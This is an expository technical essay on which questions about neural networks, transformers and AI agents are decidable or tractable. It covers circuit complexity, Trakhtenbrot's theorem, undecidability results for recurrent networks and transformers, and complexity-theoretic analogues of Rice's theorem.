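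The architecture determines how to connect these small circuits. The weights are constants, so their bits become wires fixed at 0 or 1. Every multiplication, addition and comparison gets its own gates, even if a real chip would reuse the same hardware for all of them. Each operation uses only earlier results, so the circuit has no loops.

The circuit has to fix the order of additions in a long sum, because rounding makes the result depend slightly on that order and real chips sometimes vary it between runs. Language models usually choose the next token at random, but they do so after the forward pass, which only computes a score for each token.

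The resulting circuit isn't much larger than the computation it copies. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) cites a general theorem that circuits with on the order of T log T gates can simulate any Turing machine that runs for T steps. A language model with ten billion weights does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, or roughly 2 × 10¹³ operations on 1,000 tokens. If each operation takes a few thousand gates, the circuit has somewhat under 10¹⁷ gates.

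Rice's proof does not work for finite circuits. The program T in that proof first runs a Turing machine M on an input w for as long as M takes. A circuit can simulate M only for a number of steps t fixed in advance, and if M hasn't halted by then, the circuit produces an output anyway. A decider for circuits would therefore reveal only whether M halts within t steps, which we can already find out by running M for t steps.

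### Trying every input

One can answer a semantic question about a circuit with n input bits by evaluating the circuit on all 2ⁿ inputs and checking whether the resulting table has the property in question. This is a stronger result than the trivial decidability of a single yes-or-no question, because the same algorithm works for circuits of every size. The method fails only for properties that no algorithm can check from the table, such as "has n input bits, where the nth Turing machine halts". Such properties are contrived, and an interpretability researcher is unlikely to ask about them.

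Mechanistic questions also become decidable, because one can record the value of every gate on every input. One can then check, for example, whether a given node is ever active, a question that Gurushankar and Grover proved undecidable for networks with infinitely many possible values.

The table is also a proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that no finite list of checked cases can establish that an unbounded program has no exploit. For a forward pass, a finite list can cover every case, so any proof system that can verify a circuit's evaluation can prove every true statement of this kind. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses such a proof as its baseline, running a small transformer on every possible sequence. It calls this untenable for larger models, and its other proofs use knowledge of the model's mechanism to avoid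 checking every case.

The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion inputs of two tokens, which a computer could try. There are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens and about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of 1,000 tokens. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could read 2,048 tokens, which would raise the exponent to about 9,623. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had made 10²⁰ forward passes every second since the Big Bang, together they would have tried fewer than 10¹¹⁸ inputs.

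Melo and colleagues suggest enumerating regions of inputs instead of single inputs. If a network's only nonlinear operation is to replace negative numbers with zero, it is linear within each region where the same units stay at zero, and one can analyse all the inputs in that region together. However, a network with N such units can have up to 2ᴺ regions. Most language models also contain operations that aren't linear within these regions.

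The reply is right that Rice's theorem gives no reason to think any ordinary question about a single forward pass is undecidable. But it doesn't show that anyone could answer such questions, because the only method it offers is to check every possible input, and there are too many to check. The number of inputs doesn't show that the questions are out of reach either, because some can be answered without checking every input. If a circuit's output wire is permanently set to 0, for example, one can tell without evaluating the circuit that it never outputs 1. Knowing that a circuit is finite isn't enough to determine how often such shortcuts exist, which is a question for complexity theory.

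### Bounded depth and the class TC⁰

A forward pass is shallow as well as finite. The *depth* of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps it needs when gates work in parallel wherever possible. Most results on the depth of neural networks concern the transformer, the architecture of most large language models. In each layer, an *attention* step gives every position in the text a weighted average of the values at all positions, and a small network then processes each position separately.

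Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers with limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 or, in a second version, if at most k are. A *family* of circuits has one circuit Cₙ for each input length n. A problem is in TC⁰ if some family of circuits made of threshold gates solves it, with depth at most some constant for every n and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

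Merrill and Sabharwal also require the family to be *uniform*, meaning that one program can print the circuit for any n while using very little memory. Without this condition, a family could give answers that no algorithm can compute. For example, Cₙ could ignore its input and output 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and 0 otherwise. Each circuit is trivial, but no program can print the right one for every n.

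Their proof assumes that a transformer reading n tokens stores each value in c log n bits, for some constant c. This is enough to record a position in the text but not the text itself. Two such values have n²ᶜ possible combinations, so the table for any operation on them grows only polynomially, and the table method gives a circuit of depth 3. Each layer then needs five stages:

1. It compares pairs of positions, at depth 3.
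2. It adds up the n results, which threshold gates can do at some fixed depth s.
3. It uses the comparisons to weight the values, at depth 3.
4. It adds up the weighted values, at depth s.
5. It processes each position, at depth 3.

Encoding the tokens adds 3 to the depth, so a transformer with d layers has a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. For 96 layers, the depth is 867 + 192s, regardless of input length. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32, which is even more restrictive on long inputs. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

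Circuits in TC⁰ can add, multiply, divide and sort, according to *A Satisfiability Algorithm for Sparse Depth Two Threshold Circuits* (2012). They can also determine whether an odd number of N bits are 1. A depth-three circuit can do this with about 1.5N gates by checking whether exactly one bit is 1, exactly three are, and so on. Chukhin notes that a circuit of depth h with only AND, OR and NOT gates would need a number of gates exponential in N^(1/(h−1)) for the same task.

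Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that these transformers cannot solve exactly in one forward pass for all input lengths, if certain standard conjectures hold. The problems include solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of its variables. The conjectures are needed because little about TC⁰ is certain. Nobody has even proved that it is smaller than NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this as widely believed.

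Log-precision transformers cannot compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant without the minus signs, and this limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Eric Allender's proof that no circuit family in TC⁰ can compute the permanent if the family meets a stricter uniformity condition. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that log-precision transformers meet that condition.

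All these limits concern what happens as the input length n grows. They don't rule out any particular function for a model that reads at most 1,000 tokens, because a large enough circuit of depth 3 can store the lookup table of any finite function.

Shallow networks can be hard to analyse even though TC⁰ restricts what they can compute. Evaluating a shallow circuit on one input is quick, but a semantic question usually concerns all inputs. The logic problem 3-SAT is an example. Its formulas are circuits with one layer of OR gates, each reading three variables or their negations, and a single AND gate above them. Deciding whether any input makes such a circuit output 1 is NP-complete, meaning both in NP and NP-hard, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes. Each OR gate rules out a simple set of inputs, but it can be very hard to tell whether thousands of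 them together rule out every input. Depth measures the longest chain of steps and doesn't limit how many conditions can interact.

Algorithms that exploit low depth exist, but their savings can be small. *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2018) gives algorithms that are faster than trying every input for bounded-depth threshold circuits with few wires. They rely on an algorithm for a single AND of many threshold gates, which takes about 2^(n − n^ε) steps for some constant ε > 0. For an input of 1,000 tokens, or about 16,000 bits, that algorithm would reduce 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps to about 2¹⁵⁸⁷⁴ if ε were ½.

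Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that takes a description of a threshold circuit and an input, and computes the circuit's output on that input. It is a bounded counterpart of the universal Turing machine. Anyone who could answer every question about this one network could answer the same questions about every circuit that is shallow and short enough for it to evaluate.

Knowing that a network belongs to a circuit class also doesn't explain why it works as well as it does. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) report in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* that the best proven lower bound on the size of unrestricted circuits for problems in P is only about 3.5n gates. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

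### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and machines of every size

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues, against Melo and colleagues, that restricting the question to finite, halting machines doesn't avoid undecidability. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

The theorem concerns finite structures. A structure is a set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is older than". A first-order sentence describes a structure using "every object", "some object", "and", "not" and the relations. For example, "if the relation puts the objects in a single line, some object comes last" is true in every non-empty finite structure, but false of the whole numbers in their usual order because they have no last member.

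Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure, if the sentences may use at least one relation between pairs of objects. *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) explains that these truths therefore have no reasonable deductive system. If they had one, a computer could list them by searching through all possible proofs.

The proof encodes the run of a Turing machine as a structure. For any machine M, one writes a sentence about a grid of tape cells and moments in time. The sentence states that the moments are ordered, that the tape holds the starting input at the first moment, that each later moment follows from the previous one by M's rules, and that M eventually reaches its halting state. This sentence is true in some finite structure if M halts, because the whole run then fits on a finite grid, and false in every finite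 structure if M never halts. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem. "True in some finite structure" is semi-decidable, because one can search through larger and larger grids. "False in every finite structure" is not, because otherwise both would be decidable. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) gives a computer-checked proof that starts from an undecidable puzzle about matching strings instead of the halting problem.

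Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can certify a safety property for one fixed configuration, but by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can certify every property that holds in all finite configurations. On this view, Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty from the single configuration to the class of all configurations. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee has to cover the whole class because a system that modifies itself may turn into any configuration in it.

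Every structure in this class is finite, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem depends on there being no upper limit on their size. If structures may have at most N objects, there are finitely many to check. For example, with one relation between pairs, ten objects allow 2¹⁰⁰ structures, or about 10³⁰. The theorem implies that no algorithm can calculate, from an arbitrary sentence, a size beyond which it is safe to stop searching for a structure that satisfies it. The five-state busy beaver shows how large that size can be. Its table has only ten rules, but a grid that records its whole run must cover more than 47 million steps.

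Gumbau Mezquita considers a verifier that covers "all configurations up to size n, for all n", and says that this amounts to covering all finite structures. That is correct, but only because n has no upper limit. With a fixed limit of 10¹⁰⁰ bits, which would allow 10²⁰ bits for every atom in the observable universe, the problem is decidable, although the check would be hopeless in practice. An exhaustive explanation of a trained network needs much less than this, because the network's size is known and the explanation has to cover only its permitted inputs, not every other machine that someone might build.

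Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even a single finite configuration can be intractable, and Melo and colleagues say much the same about their own method. But Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in claiming that, if P differs from PSPACE (the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), some of these checks have no sub-exponential method. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods for the hardest problems in PSPACE. Planar 3-SAT, for example, is NP-complete but has a sub-exponential algorithm, even if P differs from NP.

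The paper's section on self-modification applies Rice's theorem to a new property, whether a program keeps a safety property through its next change. It proves that for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the change preserves safety. A trained network has fixed weights, so the result doesn't apply to it as it stands. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a fixed system at a given moment, and that whether an actual system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

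The rejoinder does establish a limit on methods meant for systems of every size. Suppose engineers have a recipe, a program that prints a circuit Cₙ for each size n, and want to know whether all the circuits are safe. The construction used with Rice's theorem for always-halting programs works here too. The recipe runs machine M on input w for n steps, then prints a circuit that always outputs *yes* if M has halted and one that always outputs *no* otherwise. Each of these circuits is easy to check on its own, but an algorithm that could determine, for any recipe, whether all its circuits output only *no* would solve the halting problem. This remains true for uniform families in TC⁰, because the recipe can be changed to run M for only log n steps, which takes very little memory. Therefore, no single method can certify every design at all sizes at once, however shallow the circuits are. Engineers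 may still be able to prove that their own recipe is safe at every size.

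## Settings in which undecidability returns

A forward pass is a finite circuit because the length of its input, the number of bits in each value and the number of steps are all limited. Theorists often remove one or more of these limits to get more general results, and undecidability can then return, even for very small networks. Whether this undecidability matters for a real system depends on how closely the system fits the idealisation.

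### Recurrent networks

A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves Rice's theorem for a model of such networks. Its examples of undecidable properties include whether small changes in the input always lead to small changes in the output, and whether the network sorts its inputs into well-separated groups.

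The *RNN machine* is a model of computation with an infinite row of registers, each of which is empty or holds a whole number of any size. Four of its seven instructions come from the abacus machine, an older model that is as powerful as the Turing machine. They halt the machine, set a register to zero, add one to a register, or subtract one from it. The add and subtract instructions can also jump to another part of the program. The other three instructions are typical of neural networks. They add two vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix, or replace a vector's negative entries with zero.

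The proof shows how to translate every RNN machine into a Turing machine and every Turing machine into an RNN machine, so Rice's theorem also applies to RNN machines. But an RNN machine needs only the four abacus instructions to imitate a Turing machine, so the theorem would still hold without the three network instructions. The result is about a general-purpose computer with some neural-network operations added, and it reveals little about networks that have only those operations.

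In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) construct, for every Turing machine, an ordinary feedforward network that simulates the machine when run repeatedly, with each output used as the next input. The network has at most four units in each layer, and its state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. Each step of the machine takes a fixed number of passes through the network.

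The main trick, which goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag, is to store a whole tape in one number. Binary digits would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number in binary. A function that returns the first digit would also have to jump at that number, and these networks can compute only continuous functions. Bournez and colleagues therefore write the tape in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. A number that starts with the digit 1 is at most 1/2, and a number that starts with the digit 3 is at least 3/4. Because of this gap, two units are enough to read the first symbol b of a tape x:

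> b = max(0, 4x − 2) − max(0, 4x − 3)

For x = 55/64, this gives b = 1. The network can then remove the symbol by computing 4x − (2b + 1), which gives 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4. It writes a new symbol c at the front by computing (x + 2c + 1)/4.

One of the four numbers holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, and another holds the rest of the tape together with the machine's current state. A third holds intermediate results, and the fourth is a flag that rises above zero if the simulation ever reads a digit other than 1 or 3. The flag is needed because verification tools check whole regions of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given image, and almost no point in such a region encodes a tape. Using this flag, Bournez and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every pair of box-shaped regions, whether some starting point in the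 first region ever leads into the second.

This construction requires exact arithmetic. Each tape symbol takes up two binary digits, so a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 symbols. If the state consists of D numbers with k bits each, it can take at most 2^(kD) values, and Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that the network is then equivalent to a finite automaton with that many states. One can find every reachable state by starting from the initial state and adding successors until no new ones appear, even if the input sequences can be of any length. The question is therefore decidable, although the method is impractical for a state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each, which can take up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ values. Recurrent networks on real hardware use fixed precision, so neither undecidability result applies to them unless they also have a separate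 memory that can grow.

### Transformers on inputs of any length

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a given transformer that classifies texts accepts any text. Many practical questions have this form. For example, suppose someone explains a spam filter by saying that it rejects every message containing a certain set of words. Checking this explanation means finding out whether the filter accepts any message that contains all of them.

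They prove that the problem is undecidable for a class of transformers that use *hardmax* attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. These transformers can also use each position's number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. The proof starts from a tiling puzzle that specifies a finite set of tile types, rules for which types can be next to or below each other, and the first and last tile. The question is whether one can build a staircase that obeys the rules, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. No algorithm can answer this for every set of rules, because successive rows can record successive steps of a Turing machine.

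For each set of rules, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange construct a transformer that reads a staircase as a text, row by row. Its first two layers use the sums to compute the row and column of each tile. The third layer checks whether each tile follows the rules, given the previous tile, the next tile and the tile directly below. The fourth layer checks that every position has passed. The transformer accepts exactly the correct staircases, so an algorithm that could determine whether it accepts any text would solve the puzzle. Knowing the purpose of every layer is not enough to determine this.

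Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with log precision stay within TC⁰, but the problem remains undecidable for them. Low circuit depth therefore doesn't prevent undecidability once texts can be of any length.

The result depends on how the transformer stores numbers and how long the texts can be. In the table, NEXPTIME is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof checkable in exponential time, which makes it the exponential counterpart of NP. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

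| Arithmetic | Length of texts | Does the transformer accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, or log precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Fixed precision, position codes that repeat | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed precision, any position codes | Unlimited | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Exact | At most n tokens, with n written in binary | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-complete |
| Exact | At most n tokens, with n written as n strokes | Decidable, but NP-complete |

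The last two rows differ because complexity theory measures time against the length of the question. A limit of 10¹⁹ tokens can be written in twenty digits, so even reading one candidate text can take exponentially longer than reading the question.

With fixed precision, it is decidable whether a transformer accepts at least one text, because the transformer can distinguish only a limited number of situations. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that when position codes repeat, any sufficiently long text contains stretches whose removal doesn't change the output. If the transformer accepts at least one text, it therefore accepts one whose length is at most exponential in a fixed power of the transformer's size, so a search can stop at that length.

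The search can be even longer for other designs. Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position, sometimes restricted to earlier or to later ones. These transformers can count up to 2^(2ᴺ), which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10, while their size grows only polynomially with N. As a result, the shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size, and deciding whether it accepts any text is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports results similar to those of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange for state space models, a more recent alternative to transformers.

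Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether undecidability depends on hardmax, which real transformers don't use. Real transformers use *softmax*, which gives every position some weight and higher-scoring positions more. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) answered the question by proving that the problem is undecidable for transformers with two softmax layers, even without information about token order. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. A transformer can test an equation by counting tokens. For x² = 2y² + 1, it can accept exactly those texts with x *a*'s and y *b*'s that satisfy the equation, such as three *a*'s and two *b*'s. A transformer built this way accepts some text if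 and only if its equation has a solution.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) uses the same problem to prove undecidability for C-RASP, a simple formal language for programs that count tokens. This result is closer to practice because theorists use C-RASP to describe tasks that transformers can learn from short texts and then perform on longer ones.

Deployed transformers don't satisfy the assumptions behind these undecidability results, because they use fixed precision and accept texts only up to some maximum length. Precision can itself limit length. In a construction from *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a transformer that stores positions in r bits can number only 2ʳ tokens. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) finds that, under both limits, checking whether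 a two-layer transformer avoids a given output on all permitted texts is coNP-complete, and therefore decidable but probably intractable in general.

### Exact real numbers

Decidability can also be in doubt for a single forward pass with a fixed number of inputs, if the inputs can be any real numbers and the arithmetic is exact. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) examines the question of whether some input gives an output with a specified property. If the network's only nonlinear operation is to replace negative numbers with zero, the network is linear within each of finitely many regions. The question is then decidable, and NP-complete for properties expressed by linear inequalities. But networks that use smooth functions, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) or the similar tanh, have no such regions.

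For these networks, the question leads to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the mid-twentieth century. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers written with addition, multiplication, "less than", "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists". An example is "for every a there exists an x such that x³ + ax = 1". *Tarski's exponential function problem* is whether an algorithm can do the same for statements that may also contain eˣ.

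An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid and tanh networks. One can write the network as a list of equations, replacing each y = σ(x) with (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, and then ask whether there exist numbers that satisfy them all. To prove the converse, Isac and colleagues express multiplication and exponentials using only the operations of networks. Multiplication reduces to addition through logarithms, and for x between 0 and 1 they obtain the logarithm from the identity

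> ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x)

The last term comes from an uncommon activation function, ln(max(0, x) + 1). The two problems are therefore equivalent only for networks that may use this function as well as the usual ones. For networks limited to the usual ones, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would show that verification is decidable, but a negative answer wouldn't show that it is undecidable.

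Tarski's problem is still open in late 2026. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes its status as unknown, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still describes a positive answer as a conjecture. The best result is Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie's proof that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof of this in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still treat Schanuel's conjecture as unproved in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, published in November.

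According to Schanuel's conjecture, if none of the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ are algebraically independent. This means that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients gives zero when applied to those n numbers. The conjecture implies, for instance, that e and π are algebraically independent. It matters for decidability because an algorithm has to recognise when two expressions are exactly equal. Calculating more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but can never confirm that the expressions are equal. Schanuel's conjecture limits the coincidences that the algorithm would have to consider.

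This idealisation may therefore not bring undecidability back. The difficulty also disappears if a small error is acceptable. Bournez and colleagues consider a checker that must answer "yes" if some output comes within a distance δ of a target region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, but may give either answer in between. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, even when each layer has at most six units. Deployed networks also compute at fixed precision rather than with exact real numbers, so the exponential function can be written as a finite table.

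### Models that run in a loop

Each token that a language model produces becomes part of the input to its next forward pass. In a *chain of thought*, the model writes out intermediate steps that later passes can read, so these steps can serve as a computer's memory. Earlier proofs that transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete relied on hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax attention.

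Jiang and colleagues imitate a counter machine instead of imitating a Turing machine directly, which would require softmax attention to find the exact position of the head. A counter machine has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and Marvin Minsky showed that such machines are as powerful as Turing machines. The tokens in the chain of thought record each change to the counters, and attention finds a counter's value by comparing how often different tokens occur. When the order of the input's letters matters, the construction also needs information about the relative positions of tokens. Without it, the programs Jiang and colleagues use can't even recognise palindromes.

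The chain of thought has to be able to grow without limit, and the model has to detect a difference of one token among arbitrarily many. Deployed models meet neither condition. If a model can read only the last L tokens, from a vocabulary of V, and always outputs the token with the highest score, its text must start to repeat after at most Vᴸ further tokens. A model run in a loop therefore also needs a memory that can grow in order to be Turing-complete.

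A limit on the number of steps also restores decidability, because a loop that stops after t passes is equivalent to t copies of the network connected in a row, which is a finite circuit. Bournez and colleagues show that, for their four-unit networks, deciding whether the network can get from one region to another is NP-complete if the step limit is written in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit.

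An *agent* is a model in a loop that can use tools, such as running programs or reading and writing files. Even if the model processes only a short text at a time, it can store as much in files as the disk can hold. Agents are the deployed systems closest to a Turing machine, which also combines a fixed set of rules with a separate memory.

### A reduction with a forbidden sentence

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog post, argues that no algorithm can determine, for every language model and prompt, whether the model will ever produce a sentence that advocates violence. The post constructs a language model that simulates a Turing machine, but doesn't specify where the model stores the tape. One can give the full construction for an agent with a file.

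Let S be the forbidden sentence. Take any Turing machine T and any input x, and build an agent as follows:

1. A file stores the tape of T, the position of its head and its current state. At the start, the tape contains x.
2. In each cycle, a short program reads the current state and the symbol under the head from the file and passes them to the model.
3. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction in which to move the head, and the next state. It needs only a finite table for this, with one row for each combination of state and symbol, and a small network can store that table.
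4. The program updates the file. If T has not halted, the model writes a harmless sentence, such as "The machine is now in state 5", and the next cycle begins. If T has halted, the model writes S and the agent stops.

If T halts on x, the agent writes S after finitely many cycles. If T never halts on x, the agent writes harmless sentences forever. Suppose a checker could take the complete description of any agent, including its weights, program and files, and always determine correctly whether the agent will ever write S. Its answer would also show whether T halts on x, so, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, the checker can't exist.

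If T is a universal machine, the network's weights, including the table, can stay fixed while only the initial contents of the file vary. No algorithm can determine, for every initial file, whether this single agent will ever write S. A table with 24 rows is enough, because Yurii Rogozhin found a universal machine with four states and six symbols.

The post goes too far when it concludes that it is impossible to prevent language models from advocating violence. The reduction shows that no checker can correctly predict, for every agent, whether it will write S. It doesn't rule out an output filter like that of Melo and colleagues, which could recognise and block S without predicting anything. Recognising every sentence that advocates violence is harder, but the reduction doesn't address that difficulty, because the filter would judge one finished sentence at a time. The post recommends trying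 to reduce the risk of bad behaviour rather than eliminate it.

### The objection that memory is finite

The reduction requires a file that can grow without limit, but every physical machine has finite memory. A one-terabyte disk stores 8 × 10¹² bits, so it has 2^(8 × 10¹²) possible contents. If an agent uses only this disk, receives nothing from outside and makes no random choices, then whether it will ever write S is decidable, as is halting for any program with a fixed amount of memory. According to this objection, the undecidability results don't apply to anything anyone could build.

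An ordinary computer is also finite, but programmers still treat the halting problem as a real limit on what they can find out about their programs. One reason is that no one could wait for a computer to go through 2^(8 × 10¹²) configurations, so the bound is useless to them. Another is that the amount of memory is not part of the program, and the same program can run on a machine with more. A proof that a sorting program works for lists of every length remains valid when the memory grows. For most purposes, an unbounded machine is therefore the better model of a computer.

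The objection is nevertheless correct about decidability. A theorem about unbounded machines doesn't make any question about a finite machine undecidable, however large the machine is. But the construction used in the proof carries over to the bounded case. Bournez and colleagues prove their NEXPTIME-completeness result with the same simulation of Turing machines as their undecidability result, adding a step limit. Some questions about bounded systems therefore provably take more than polynomial time in the worst case.

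The analogy with ordinary computers works badly for a forward pass, because nobody can increase the memory or the number of steps without changing the computation. These limits are also small enough to be informative, as the results on circuit depth show. The analogy works much better for an agent, because its files can grow while its weights stay the same, and one task may take a few cycles and another many thousands. A chain of thought within a single context window is an intermediate case, because its length can vary greatly between questions but has a known maximum.

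An exhaustive explanation of the weights must account for the model's output on every text that fits into its input, which is a finite task. An exhaustive explanation of an agent must also account for what happens over any number of cycles, starting from any files. For the agent with 24 rules, the first task is trivial, but no algorithm can complete the second. So an agent's weights may be easy to explain even if nobody can predict what the agent will eventually do. Even a complete explanation of the weights leaves out the program that runs the loop, the contents of the files and the responses of any tools. Developers can make the agent's behaviour decidable by limiting the number of cycles and the size of everything it reads, but there will usually still be far too many possible files and responses to check one by one.

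## Versions of Rice's theorem for finite circuits

Ordinary semantic questions about a finite circuit are all decidable, so a version of Rice's theorem for circuits has to be about how long they take to decide. Simply replacing "program" with "circuit" and "undecidable" with "not solvable in polynomial time" makes the theorem false. "Outputs 0 when every input bit is 0" is a nontrivial semantic property, and evaluating the circuit once decides it. For Turing machines the same property is undecidable, because that single run may never end.

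Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan pointed this out in the 1990s, and limited the theorem to properties that don't single out any particular input. A few years later, a group of cryptographers kept the full range of properties but conjectured that the only easy ones are those that can be decided by running the circuit. The conjecture matters for interpretability because it implies that reading a circuit has no general advantage over testing it.

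### Counting accepted inputs

A circuit with one output bit *accepts* an input if it outputs 1 on that input. In *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, Borchert and Stephan (1996) studied properties that depend only on how many inputs a circuit accepts. Each set A of non-negative integers defines such a *counting property*, which a circuit has if the number of inputs it accepts is in A. If A contains only 0, the property is "accepts nothing", and if A is the set of odd numbers, it is "accepts an odd number of inputs". They proved that every counting property is UP-hard except the two trivial ones, for which A is empty or contains every non-negative integer.

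*UP* is the class of problems in NP for which every "yes" answer has exactly one proof of the required form. An example is "does this number have a prime factor smaller than k?", where the proof is the full list of the number's prime factors in increasing order, which is unique. UP contains P and may be smaller than NP, so UP-hardness is a weaker result than NP-hardness. Even so, a polynomial-time algorithm for any nontrivial counting property could be used to factor large numbers quickly.

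The proof uses a boundary of A, a number ℓ such that exactly one of ℓ and ℓ + 1 belongs to A. Every nontrivial A has at least one. A standard method turns any question in UP into a circuit D that accepts one input if the answer is "yes" and none if it is "no". We then change D so that it also accepts ℓ other inputs. The new circuit accepts ℓ + 1 inputs if the answer is "yes" and ℓ if it is "no", so an algorithm that decides whether the number of accepted inputs belongs to A also answers the original question.

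Consider the property "accepts a prime number of inputs" for circuits with four input bits a, b, c and d, which have 16 possible inputs. The circuit (a AND b) OR (c AND d) accepts 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of them, so it has the property. The circuit (a OR b) AND (c OR d) accepts 3 × 3 = 9, so it doesn't. Three is prime and four is not, so we can take ℓ = 3. Let D be a circuit on b, c and d that accepts at most one input, and build a four-input circuit E as follows:

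- If a = 0, E accepts when bcd is 000, 001 or 010, and rejects otherwise.
- If a = 1, E gives the same output as D.

E accepts three inputs if D accepts none, and four if D accepts one. For instance, if D is b AND (NOT c) AND d, it accepts only 101, and E accepts 0000, 0001, 0010 and 1101. E therefore accepts a prime number of inputs exactly when D accepts none. With four bits we could simply try D on all its inputs, but the same construction works with a thousand bits, when D may encode the factoring of a large number.

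### Stronger hardness results

The construction fails if D can accept two inputs, because E then accepts five, which is prime again. Hemaspaandra and Rothe overcame this in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* by also counting pairs. In the example, their circuit would accept three fixed inputs, plus one for each input that D accepts and one for each pair of different inputs that D accepts. If D accepts h inputs, the total is 3 + h + h(h − 1)/2. When h is 0, 1 or 2, this is 3, 4 or 6, of which only 3 is prime.

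Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended this method to larger groups of inputs to prove that every nontrivial counting property is hard for UP_O(1), the class of NP problems for which every "yes" answer has at most k proofs, for some fixed k. Like Borchert and Stephan, they assume only that A is neither empty nor the set of all whole numbers.

Their other theorem reaches a larger class, SPP, but needs a stronger hypothesis. A problem is in SPP if one can turn each question into a circuit that accepts either 2ᵐ or 2ᵐ + 1 inputs, for some easily computed m, with the larger number meaning "yes". To separate these two cases, one must find a boundary of A above 2ᵐ in polynomial time. Hemaspaandra and Rothe therefore require A to be *P-constructibly bi-infinite*. This means that one polynomial-time algorithm can take any string and output a member of A that is at least as long, and another can do the same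 for numbers outside A. One can then find a boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a number outside A and a larger one inside it.

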